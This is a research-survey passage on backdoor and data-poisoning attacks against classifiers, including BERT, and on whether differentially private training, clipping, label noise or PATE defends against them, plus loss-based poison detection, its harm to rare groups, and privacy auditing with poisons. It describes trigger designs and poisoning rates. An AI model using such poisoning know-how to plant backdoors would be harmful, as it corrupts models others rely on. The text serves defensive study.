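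Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from text length. The questions average 11 words, so a two-word trigger makes up a larger part of a question than of a 292-word review. They poisoned about 0.4% of both the reviews and the questions, so the poisoning rate cannot explain the difference.

Combining clipping and noise worked better than either alone. On the questions, attack success was about 95% with only a clipping bound of 10⁻⁶ and 80.2% with only a noise multiplier of 0.1. Using both reduced it to 30.8%, with clean accuracy at 87.4%, about the same as with noise alone. This is some of the better evidence that noise contributes something that clipping does not, though the remaining attack success is still a serious problem.

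A second attack used phrases chosen to mislead a clean model, such as "unfunny, unfunny, unfunny". The trend was similar, and again the questions were hardest to defend. With a noise multiplier of 0.1, a convolutional network classified 70.4% of them correctly and gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of those with the trigger. For this attack, the appendix lists the same eight success rates for two different models on the film reviews, so at least one row must be a mistake.

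Private training also took longer. With a tight clipping bound, the models needed 28.7 passes over the data on average, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training.

### DP-SGD on a pretrained image model

To explain why earlier studies disagreed, Razmi and colleagues varied more settings than anyone before them. They randomly chose a base class and a target class, put a 4 × 4 patch in the corner of half the base class's training images, and relabeled those images as the target class. On CIFAR-10, this poisons 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. They trained only a small classifier on top of ResNet-50, a larger image network pretrained on ImageNet. For MNIST, they trained a small network from scratch. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, because it weakens backdoors by itself.

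Razmi and colleagues first fixed the clipping bound at 1.2 and raised the noise multiplier. Clean accuracy fell from 91.24% without the defense, and attack success fell from 98.1%, at rates that depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Models trained with plain SGD resisted the attack better than those trained with RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, but lost slightly more accuracy.

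Razmi and colleagues also fixed the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping bound. Neither accuracy nor attack success rose or fell steadily as the bound changed. With plain SGD, the pattern of attack success depended on whether the learning rate was 0.1 or 0.01. This may follow from the DP-SGD formula. When the bound is tight enough to shorten every gradient, the step size is proportional to the clipping bound times the learning rate, so the model barely moves if both are small. RMSProp rescales its steps and largely cancels this effect. The model with the 0.01 learning rate stood out at the tight end of the range, and they speculate that it could hardly learn ordinary images and kept the repetitive, striking patch instead. This could also explain the CIFAR-10 failure in Gao and colleagues' test.

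The amount of poison also mattered. When the attacker patched at most 10% of the base class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 1 reduced attack success to zero and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Razmi and colleagues then found that ε = 2 was the largest value at which DP-SGD kept this smaller attack's success at or below 1%. Clean accuracy at that setting was 88.67%, less than three points below that of the model trained without noise.

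Noise alone cannot explain the good result when 10% of the base class was poisoned. An earlier version of the paper by Razmi and colleagues lists batches of 512 images and 50 passes over the data. With these settings, 500 poisoned images whose gradients all pointed the same way would stand about 64 standard deviations above the noise, even with a noise multiplier of 5.6. The attack still failed, so the gradients cannot have kept adding up in this way. The other 90% of the base class kept its correct labels and presumably counteracted the poisoned images.

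### Noise on labels only

A backdoor of this kind depends on false labels, so a defender might randomize only the labels. Label differential privacy formalizes this approach. It uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but two datasets count as adjacent if they differ in the label of one example. This guarantee is weaker, since it does not hide whether an image was in the training set, but it needs less noise. Razmi and colleagues were the first to test it against backdoors.

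The simplest method is randomized response, which sometimes replaces a label with another one at random. With K possible labels it keeps the original with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

At ε = 1 with ten classes, randomized response keeps an example's given label with a probability of only 23%, far too low for accurate training. If the method could narrow the choice to two plausible labels, the probability would be 73%. LP-2ST, one of the two algorithms that Razmi and colleagues tested, narrows the choice by training a first model on part of the data, using it to pick the most likely labels for each remaining example, and randomizing only among those.

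Razmi and colleagues expected the noise to weaken the association between the patch and the target label. At ε = 1, LP-2ST reduced attack success from 98.1% to 39% and accuracy to 78%. The narrowing step may also help. A patched image still looks like its true class, so the first model will probably rank both the true class and the attacker's class near the top. Razmi and colleagues suspect that when the algorithm relies heavily on these predictions, it tends to choose the true class, which undoes the attacker's false label.

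The second algorithm, ALIBI, adds Laplace noise (which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise) to the labels once, then uses Bayes' rule during training to estimate the original labels. Against the full attack, it lowered accuracy and attack success roughly together, so it offered a poor tradeoff. Against the smaller attack, it kept the highest accuracy of the four methods, 89.53% at ε = 2, with attack success of at most 1%. Training took 59 seconds, compared with 140 for DP-SGD.

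These experiments all used false labels. Gao and colleagues' table includes an attack with correct labels, where LP-2ST would have no false labels to correct, so the defense could well be weaker against it.

### Voting by models trained on separate data

In Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), the developer trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each of several disjoint parts of the private data, as in deep partition aggregation. The teachers then label a set of public, unlabeled examples by majority vote, with Gaussian noise added to the vote counts. A final model, the student, trains only on these labeled public examples. Each private record affects only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote per example, and the noise can hide that change. In the version that Razmi and colleagues used, the student also skips any example whose leading label gets too few votes.

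The student should resist triggers for two reasons. First, a poisoned example, like any private record, can change only one teacher's vote. Second, the student learns the backdoor only if triggered images appear among the public examples and the teachers give them the attacker's label. Teachers with a backdoor behave normally on ordinary images, so an attacker who cannot alter the public data would seem to have no way to pass the backdoor to the student.

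Razmi and colleagues set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as public data, some of them poisoned, and trained 200 teachers on the remaining 40,000, with 200 images each. With half of one class poisoned, the attacker could get poisoned images to nearly every teacher, about ten each on average. Increasing the number of teachers lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, because each teacher had less data and they agreed less often, including on the attacker's label.

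The vote threshold worked best. It discarded examples on which the teachers disagreed, which removed many triggered images and reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding noise to the vote helped less. Defeating the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that accuracy dropped sharply. Even at a noise level of 175, ε was 4 when all 10,000 public examples were labeled. PATE without noise gave the best result in the full comparison on CIFAR-10, but it has no privacy guarantee.

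PATE performed less well against the smaller attack, where its noiseless version reached 85.02% clean accuracy, below DP-SGD and ALIBI, and took 220 seconds. PATE also requires suitable public data, which the other methods do not.

### Whether the privacy guarantee does the work

Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea argued in 2021 that differential privacy cannot by itself defend against poisoning. As Razmi and colleagues summarize the argument, the robustness of DP-SGD may come from parameters other than its noise.

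The experiments support much of this. Clipping stopped the MNIST backdoor without noise, and therefore with no privacy guarantee. PATE did best with its noise turned off. The guarantee is also far too weak to explain the cases where private training worked. For 500 poisoned images at ε = 2, group privacy bounds the attack success rate only at e¹⁰⁰⁰ times its baseline, which is no limit, yet attack success stayed at or below 1%.

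Noise did reduce attack success in some experiments. In Hong and colleagues' targeted attack, clipping failed against several poisoned records, and only noise stopped them. Adding noise to clipping cut the trigger's success on short questions from about 95% to 31%. Razmi and colleagues found that more noise lowered attack success with every optimizer they tried. In these cases the noise interfered with learning the backdoor, but the formal guarantee would have allowed the attack to succeed.

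Slower learning is a third possible explanation, but it is hard to separate from clipping and noise because both cause it. Razmi and colleagues tracked the error on clean and poisoned examples during training. Without privacy noise, the error on poisoned examples fell below the error on clean ones within the first few passes, so the model learned the patch before the photographs. At ε = 1 the order reversed for DP-SGD and both label methods. DP-SGD resisted the poison mainly in the early passes, and Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training before the model fits the poisoned examples. A useful test would compare a noisy model with an ordinary one stopped at the same clean accuracy. If the attack succeeded about as often against both, the noise would protect the model little more than stopping early does.

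### Where the disagreement comes from

Each pair of numbers in the table gives a typical result with ordinary training, then with the defense.

| Study | Data and model | Poisoned examples | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | MNIST, small network | 600 | Clipping bound 1, no noise | 98.95% → 97.84% | 97.12% → 0.35% |
| Du and colleagues | MNIST, small network | 3,000 | Clipping bound 1, noise multiplier 0.1 | 99.11% → 97.34% | 98.1% → 0.39% |
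| Xu and colleagues | Film reviews, BERT | 100 | Clipping bound 10⁻⁵, no noise | 88.2% → 84.8% | 90.7% → −0.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Short questions, BERT | 25 | Clipping bound 10⁻⁶, noise multiplier 0.1 | 95.8% → 87.4% | 100% → 30.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 500 | Noise multiplier 0.1 | 94.68% → 71.40% | 100% → 99.90% |
| Razmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-50 | 500 | DP-SGD at ε = 2 | 91.24% → 88.67% | 98.1% (with 2,500 poisoned) → at most 1% |

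The last two rows conflict most sharply. Both experiments used the same photographs, about the same number of poisoned images, and a small patch with false labels, but they had opposite outcomes. The main difference is probably pretraining. Razmi and colleagues' network could already recognize ordinary objects, so the part they trained had to learn only which features go with which of ten labels, which it could do despite a lot of noise. Gao and colleagues replaced parts of their network to suit DP-SGD and appear to have trained all of it from scratch. Its clean accuracy fell to 71%, and it had learned the ordinary classes much less well than the patch.

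Other differences could matter too. Razmi and colleagues patched only one class, so the patch had to override a single kind of object, and many unpatched images of that object kept their correct labels. They also searched for settings that kept accuracy high and attack success low, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. They note that the clipping bound is hard to choose without knowing the attack.

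The effect of the number of poisoned examples varied across studies. On MNIST, increasing it from 300 to 3,000 made no difference once clipping was in place. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from about 500 to 2,500 turned a complete defense into a partial one. The effect of model size is also unclear. In Xu and colleagues' tests with noise alone, removing the backdoor on film reviews took a smaller noise multiplier for BERT than for a convolutional network of 4.3 million parameters, but on encyclopedia entries it took a larger one. Only BERT was pretrained, so these tests cannot isolate the effect of size.

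The benchmarks are small by current standards. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found that more than 73% of them relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Few papers tested attacks whose poisoned examples are correctly labeled, and almost none tested an attacker who knows the defense. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defenses on harder data and stealthier attacks, the defenses performed substantially worse. The experiments on noisy training share these weaknesses. Their largest model is BERT, which has 109 million parameters and served only as a classifier, and the attackers chose their triggers without regard to clipping or noise. These experiments don't show how much noise it would take to remove a backdoor from a large generative language model, or how much that noise would hurt the model's performance.

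## Finding poisoned samples with a noisily trained model

Training that keeps a backdoor out of a model usually also costs accuracy. A developer who could find the poisoned examples could delete them and train an ordinary, more accurate model on the rest. Du and colleagues proposed using the privately trained model to find them:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset with DP-SGD. Clipping and noise make it underfit examples that few others resemble.
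2. Compute the finished model's loss on every training example. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the example's label.
3. Rank the examples by loss and flag the highest.

Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to an image of a 3 and labels it 4. A model that has not learned the trigger might give "3" a probability of 98% and "4" 0.1%. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the assigned label, so the marked image has a loss of 6.9, while an ordinary 3 has a loss of 0.02. If the model has learned the trigger and gives "4" a probability of 99%, the marked image has a loss of 0.01 and looks like the best-fitted data in the set.

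The method suits a developer who collects data from strangers but controls the training. Du and colleagues note that the detection stage does not protect privacy, because its purpose is to single out individual records.

### What the theorem guarantees

Du and colleagues support the method with a theorem about outliers. They define an outlier as a sample whose loss under h\*, the model with the lowest average loss on normal data, exceeds that average by at least a threshold T. A poisoned image with a false label meets this definition as long as h\* ignores the trigger. A poisoned image with a correct label generally doesn't, because h\* fits it well, so the theorem does not cover attacks that don't change the labels.

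Suppose the training set holds n normal samples and c outliers, and an (ε, δ)-private algorithm trains a model h on it. With probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\mathbb E[\ell(h,\tilde z)]-\mathbb E[\ell(h,z)]\;\ge\;T-2\left(\xi+(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac2\gamma}+e^{c\varepsilon}-1+c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right).$$

The left side is the average gap between the loss on an outlier and the loss on a normal sample z. A large gap makes outliers easy to find. On the right, ξ measures how far the private algorithm's loss on any sample can be from that of h\*, and it grows with the noise. The terms with c come from group privacy and limit how much c outliers can change the model. The square-root term accounts for the chance that the n normal samples are unrepresentative.

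A smaller ε keeps the outliers from influencing the model, but it also makes the model worse on all samples. The theorem therefore suggests using a moderate amount of noise, and more when there are more outliers.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee at ordinary settings. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1 and the bracketed expression must stay below one half for the bound to be informative. With 60,000 samples, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is about 570. Bringing it below one half would take an ε of about 0.0015, and a model trained with that much noise would learn almost nothing. The term also grows with the size of the dataset, although more data normally makes private training easier. Even without this term, a single outlier at ε = 1 contributes e − 1 ≈ 1.7, which already exceeds one half. The theorem helps explain which way the effects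 go, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

### Letters hidden among digits

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on outliers that no attacker had designed. They replaced between 0.1% and 10% of the 60,000 MNIST digits with images of the letters A to J in various fonts. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, using the reconstruction error as the loss. All the private runs used a clipping bound of 1.

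They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR summarizes both over every threshold. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of outliers in the data.

| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
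|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.92 | 92.12 | 84.33 | 72.16 |
| Clipping only | 99.89 | 98.30 | 83.86 | 77.80 |
| Noise multiplier 0.1 | 100 | 98.44 | 92.23 | 85.56 |
| Noise multiplier 1 | 100 | 98.28 | 94.92 | 81.87 |
| Noise multiplier 5 | 99.87 | 98.51 | 96.78 | 95.25 |
| Noise multiplier 10 | 90.24 | 91.88 | 96.60 | 97.07 |
| Noise multiplier 50 | 65.94 | 70.34 | 86.58 | 88.49 |

With 60 letters in the data, the ordinary autoencoder ranked them almost perfectly. A noise multiplier of 10 made the result worse, presumably because the model then reconstructed many ordinary digits badly too. With 6,000 letters, the ordinary autoencoder learned to reproduce them and lost much of its ability to distinguish them from digits. Clipping alone recovered only a few points, and adding noise recovered most of the rest. At a multiplier of 50 the model did not converge well. The best noise level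 rose with the number of letters, as the theorem's terms suggest.

In this experiment, noise clearly had an effect that clipping did not, but the formal privacy guarantee can't explain it. If the clipped gradients of 6,000 letters all pointed the same way, together they would be about 270 standard deviations above the noise even at a multiplier of 10. More likely, the noise kept the model from learning fine detail, which it needed more for letters in many fonts than for the common strokes of digits.

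The same models also ranked new images. On a test set of 10,000 digits and 1,000 letters, noise raised the score from 68.14 to 97.46 for the models trained on 10% letters. Du and colleagues caution that a group making up a tenth of a dataset may be legitimate data that a model should learn, and that each pass over the data took up to 80 times as long with DP-SGD.

### Unusual events in system logs

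Their second test used real data, the logs of a Hadoop file system running on 203 Amazon machines. An existing detector, DeepLog, trains a recurrent network on normal sequences of log messages to predict the next message. It raises an alarm when the actual message is not among the network's k most likely predictions. Du and colleagues trained the same network with DP-SGD and tested it on 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal sessions.

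The noise mainly reduced missed anomalies. In its best published result, DeepLog missed 619 anomalies and raised 833 false alarms. With a noise multiplier of 1 and k = 18, the private version missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms. With a multiplier of 0.25 and k = 15, it missed 123 and raised 1,040. Du and colleagues report F-measures (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 96.3% for both settings, compared with at most 93.81% when they ran DeepLog themselves. But the published DeepLog counts give an F-measure of about 95.7%, so the gain over the original result is smaller.

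This result shows that a noisily trained model can be better at detecting new kinds of events, but it provides little evidence about poisoned training data, because all 4,855 training sessions were normal. Noise also changes the best threshold. Ordinary DeepLog did better with a small k and the private version with a larger one, because the noise lowered the probabilities of normal messages as well.

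### Ranking backdoored digits

The backdoor test used the four-pixel trigger and the small MNIST classifier described in the section on models trained in one place. The table gives the AUPR for finding the poisoned images among the 60,000 training images. The last row comes from a second series of runs.

| Training | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.01 | 27.02 | 14.85 |
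| Clipping only | 91.22 | 92.11 | 95.33 |
| Noise multiplier 0.005 | 92.64 | 94.04 | 94.76 |
| Noise multiplier 0.01 | 92.24 | 94.03 | 93.40 |
| Noise multiplier 0.05 | 90.76 | 95.11 | 95.09 |
| Noise multiplier 0.1 | 92.16 | 94.85 | 95.33 |
| Noise multiplier 0.5 | 90.00 | 93.46 | 95.37 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, and nearly all of it comes from clipping. Adding noise raised the score by at most three points at 1% poisoning and by almost nothing at 5%. Du and colleagues conclude that higher poisoning rates require more noise, as with the letters, but the differences between noise levels here are too small and irregular to show that. The clipping bound mattered about as much as the noise. With the noise multiplier fixed at 0.5 and 1% of the images poisoned, the score ranged from 88.05 at a bound of 3 to 93.49 at a bound of 2.

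Du and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. With ordinary training and 1% poisoning, the AUROC is 95.23%, but the AUPR is only 27.02%. Because there are 99 clean images for every poisoned one, a 5% chance of being outranked by a given clean image puts about 2,800 clean images ahead of a typical poisoned one. A high AUROC can therefore make a detector look usable when most of the images it flags are clean.

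The experiment measures only the ranking. It does not test whether deleting the flagged images and retraining without clipping removes the backdoor and restores accuracy, the result that would make detection worthwhile.

### When the model has already learned the trigger

Ordinary training gave the worst rankings at the poisoning rates where the backdoor worked best. High loss identifies poisoned samples only when the model has not learned the trigger, so the detector works only if the noisy training has already stopped the backdoor.

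That condition failed in Gao and colleagues' photograph experiments, where most of the backdoors survived DP-SGD. The poisoned photographs would presumably have had very low loss, while the clean photographs the model misclassified would have had high loss. A developer who deleted the highest-loss images would have removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones.

Several later defenses use the opposite rule and flag examples with low loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that in ordinary training the loss on backdoored examples drops abruptly in the early passes, and faster for stronger attacks, while the loss on clean examples falls steadily. The method isolates the examples with the lowest loss early on, then reverses the direction of training on them so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label. It worked against ten attacks, while Du and colleagues tried only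 a single trigger on MNIST.

Either rule can be right, depending on the amount of clipping and noise. In the loss curves by Razmi and colleagues, poisoned examples had lower loss than clean ones without privacy noise and higher loss at ε = 1. The two groups must overlap somewhere between those settings, and neither rule works there. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell which rule, if either, applies to a given model.

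Even in ordinary training, loss does not perfectly separate poisoned samples from clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that some clean samples have losses as low as the poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold splits the data precisely. Its method deliberately strengthens the backdoor by training on the low-loss samples, where poison is concentrated, and unlearning the high-loss samples, which are mostly clean. The resulting model's loss identifies poisoned samples far better. The method then removes them and trains a new model on the rest.

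Detection also depends on which layers the developer trains. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a detector called Confusion Training, which makes a model unlearn clean data so that it concentrates on the backdoor. Poisoned and clean samples remained clearly separated when the developer fine-tuned the whole network, but when the developer trained only a three-layer classification head on top of a fixed network, many clean samples also had low loss and the separation disappeared. Razmi and colleagues also trained only a small classifier on top of a pretrained network, and it is unclear whether a high-loss detector would work there.

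### Rare but honest examples

A model that underfits unusual examples underfits honest ones as well as poisoned ones. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) described as a harm the fact that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more on underrepresented groups than on common ones. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their detector exploits the same effect.

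Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Ordinary training still classified 97% of test 8s correctly. DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8 (ε = 6.23) classified only 77% of them correctly, compared with 98% of the well-represented 2s. If the error rate were the same on the training 8s, the model would misclassify about 115 of the 500, each with a high loss. In the Du experiment at 0.5% poisoning, the attacker planted only 300 images. No one seems to have combined the two setups and counted how many correctly labeled 8s would rank among the poisoned images, but by loss alone, an odd-looking 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 is hard to distinguish from an 8 with a false label.

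Clipping and noise hurt the rare class mostly in combination. With either one alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, whose gradients are long because the model fits them badly. Clipping shortens those gradients enough for the noise to drown them out. This suggests leaving the noise out of the detector. On the backdoored digits, clipping alone accounted for almost all of the effect, and it would probably raise fewer false alarms on rare classes than clipping with substantial noise.

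Groups of people are at risk as well as digits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker faces. They found the same pattern in a sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Deleting the highest-loss examples from such data would probably remove a disproportionate share of the smaller group, making the retrained model worse for those people even if the data contained no poison.

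The false alarms are hard to predict because a group's small size is not their only cause. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) measured a drop in accuracy of 0.07 on well-represented classes and 0.68 on an underrepresented one, but on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the complexity of a group's data matters as well as its size. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tabular data, faces and digits with many combinations of learning rate, clipping bound and other settings, mostly at ε = 5. Choosing the settings that gave the private model its best performance improved the tradeoff but did not reliably remove the unequal effect on different groups.

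Recent theory explains why, in a simplified setting. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network whose inputs contain a strong feature shared by the whole class and weaker patterns that vary from image to image. An ordinary network learns the shared feature and also memorizes the weaker patterns, which are needed to classify atypical images. Clipping shrinks each memorization step, and noise disturbs what is left. In the paper's experiments at ε = 8 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, private models were much less accurate on the most atypical test images than on the most typical ones, while ordinary models did about equally well on both. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) likewise finds that privately trained models most often misclassify samples with rare features.

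The same theory suggests a deeper problem for the detector, which could rank clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones. In the synthetic experiments by Zhang and colleagues, private models still reached nearly optimal accuracy when the shared feature was strong enough. A bold patch that the attacker repeats in hundreds of images with the same label is such a feature, but an unusual animal in a clean photograph is not. If this reading is right, DP-SGD could learn the patch and misclassify the animal.

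### Choosing how much to flag

The scores in the tables above average over all thresholds, so they don't show which threshold a developer should choose. A developer who flags 1% of MNIST (600 images) when the attacker has poisoned 0.5% will delete at least 300 clean images even with a perfect ranking. Losing those images is harmful if they are most of the 8s, but not if they are ordinary 1s. If the dataset contains no poison, every deleted image is clean. Abad and colleagues criticize backdoor research for reporting too little about how defenses behave on clean data, and the Du experiments have the same gap because every dataset in them contained poison.

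The best noise level is also hard to know in advance because it depends on the percentage of outliers, which a developer rarely knows. When the outliers were letters in a dataset of digits, the best noise multiplier was at most 1 for 0.1% outliers and 10 for 10%. Du and colleagues advise that a little noise is almost always helpful and that developers can increase it as long as the model converges. Their results mostly support this, though a multiplier of 10 lowered detection performance by nearly ten points at 0.1% outliers.

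Later detectors handle the threshold differently. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) records each example's loss over several passes of ordinary training and compares the resulting curve with those of a few examples known to be clean. The developer doesn't have to decide whether high or low loss is suspicious, but still has to choose what fraction to reject. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters data for fine-tuning large language models, derives its threshold from the dataset. It splits each example's gradient matrix into components and uses their strengths, called singular values, to measure how evenly the gradient is spread across them. Poisoned examples have a more even spread than clean ones. The method needs neither clipping nor noise.

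### Other ways to get an untainted reference

Research on finding backdoored samples appears to have moved away from privacy noise since 2019. *ALTBI* (2024), a detector for general outliers, includes runs under DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 10, a noise multiplier of 0.7 and ε of at most 10, but it does not address backdoors. Du and colleagues used noise to try to get a reference that the trigger had not influenced, and newer backdoor detectors are designed to get one from a better source.

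*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, to classify the suspect images without training on them. The method flags images whose labels differ strongly from CLIP's predictions. Because CLIP never trained on the attacker's data, the reference stays clean however strong the trigger is, which noise could not guarantee on photographs. However, CLIP must already be good at the task. When poisoned images have correct labels, this comparison can't identify them, so the method instead flags images with unusually low loss in a model trained normally on the suspect data.

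*SCR* (2026) relies on a small set of images known to be clean. It tries to rebuild the internal features of each suspect image as a mixture of features from clean images of the same class, and keeps the remainder. The method then searches for a direction shared across remainders, which a common trigger would produce but a single odd photograph would not. This addresses the weakness of ranking by loss more directly than adding noise does, because it tests whether the unusual examples are unusual in the same way. It would still have trouble with an unpoisoned subgroup that has a distinctive look and is missing from the clean set.

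## Using backdoors to measure the privacy of training

A developer can also use poison to test the noisy training itself. Under group privacy, k poisoned records can make any outcome at most e^{kε} times as likely (leaving δ aside). If poisoned training produces some outcome far more often than clean training does, ε cannot be small. Ma and colleagues had used this connection to argue that privacy protects against poisoning. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, reversed it. Solving the inequality for ε gives

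$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac1k\,\ln\frac{\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]}{\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]},$$

where D₀ is the clean dataset, D_k is the same dataset with k poisoned records, and S is any set of models the auditor chooses.

The ε that a developer reports is an upper bound, and a better proof might lower it. An audit gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two. If the lower bound is above the reported ε, the proof or the code is wrong.

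### The test step by step

Jagielski and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a training set and make a copy in which poisons replace k of the records.
2. Train 500 models on each version. Give every model a score that should rise if the poison had an effect, such as how strongly it favors the poison's label on the poisoned point compared with a blank input.
3. Pick the score threshold that best separates the two groups.
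4. Train 500 new models on each version and count how many pass the threshold.
5. Allow for sampling error. Replace the rate among poisoned models with a cautious lower limit and the rate among clean models with a cautious upper limit, so that both limits hold together with 99% confidence.
6. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two limits and divide it by k.

As an invented example, suppose k = 4, and 300 of the 500 poisoned models pass the threshold, compared with 100 of the 500 clean ones. The raw rates are 60% and 20%, which would give ln(3)/4 ≈ 0.27. The cautious limits are about 54% and 25%, so the audit reports ln(0.54/0.25)/4 ≈ 0.19. This result would be consistent with a claim of ε = 1 for this training, but would refute a claim of ε = 0.1 with 99% confidence.

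The number of training runs caps the result. Even if all 500 poisoned models pass and no clean model does, the limits are 98.9% and 1.1%, so the audit can report at most 4.54/k, which is 4.54 for one poison and 0.57 for eight. Adding poisons makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but dividing by k offsets some of the gain. DP-SGD has a small δ that changes the formula slightly, but Jagielski and colleagues found that it made little difference because none of their rates came very close to zero.

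### Measured and proven privacy in 2020

Each audit takes 2,000 training runs, so Jagielski and colleagues used small models, either logistic regression or a two-layer network with 32 neurons per layer. They trained on 6,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers, 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars, and 10,000 of the shopping records that Hong and colleagues also used. For CIFAR-10, they trained only the last part of a pretrained network. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 poisons and kept the best result. Choosing the best of four audits raises the chance of an overstated bound from 1% to at most 4%.

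The table gives their results for the two-layer network with a clipping bound of 1. In the "fixed start" column, every training run began from the same parameters. In the other columns, each run began from new random parameters, as is usual.

| Proven ε | Clothing, fixed start | Clothing, random start | Shopping records, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
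| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| No noise, no guarantee | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

When every run started from the same parameters, the measured values for the clothing pictures were 4.2 to 7.7 times smaller than the proven ones across all the clipping bounds tested. This is a fair test because the proof holds for any starting parameters, including ones the attacker knows. Random starting parameters make the runs differ for reasons unrelated to the poison, which probably hides some of its effect.

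A low value may mean either that training is private or that the auditor's poison was weak. In the last row, the audit of the clothing model with a random start found only 0.42 even without noise.

The clipping bound affected the measured ε more than the amount of noise did. At a proven ε of 4 with a random start, the measured ε for the clothing model rose from 0.08 to 0.54 as the bound went from 0.5 to 2. The proven ε stayed the same because it depends on the noise multiplier, not the clipping bound. Training accuracy was 96% to 98% in every setting. So a few poisoned examples can affect one model several times more than another with the same guarantee and about the same accuracy. This is consistent with the experiments in which clipping provided most of the defense against backdoors.

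### Why some poisons survive clipping better

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of the image. With clipping and no noise, the measured ε never exceeded 0.11 on the clothing images. It never exceeded zero on the photographs, because changing the pretrained model's behavior takes many more poisoned examples.

A backdoor that pairs an ordinary trigger with a false label relies on long gradients. Without clipping, doubling the length of the poisoned examples' gradients halves the number of them the attacker needs. Clipping removes this advantage because it scales every gradient above the bound down to the same length. The poisoned gradients can then stand out only by their direction. If ordinary examples also move the model back and forth along that direction, the effect of a few clipped poisoned gradients can't be distinguished from theirs.

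The poisons that Jagielski and colleagues designed push in a direction along which the ordinary data vary little, so even a short push stands out. On the clothing pictures, they gave measured values 3.84 times as large on average as the white square did. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) found that these poisons weaken as the data become more evenly spread in all directions, since no direction then has unusually little variation. Lu and colleagues audited with a single altered record, and extended the method to logistic regression with other kinds of privacy noise, naive Bayes classifiers and random forests.

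### How tight the analysis of DP-SGD is

The gap in 2020 could have remained because the proofs were too pessimistic or because the poisons were too weak. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations by giving the attacker more power in stages.

The proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker much stronger than someone who slips a record into a dataset. This attacker sees the model after every update, can insert any gradient in place of a real example's, and can choose the rest of the dataset. With one randomly chosen extra record and access only to the finished model, the audit measured an ε of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, against a proven ε of 4. A specially crafted record raised the measured value, but only to about a tenth of the proven one. Seeing all the intermediate models added little by itself. When the attacker had every power the proof allows, the audit measured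 3.6 against the proven 4. The proven ε is therefore nearly tight in that worst case, and proving a lower ε for the same noise would require extra assumptions about the attacker.

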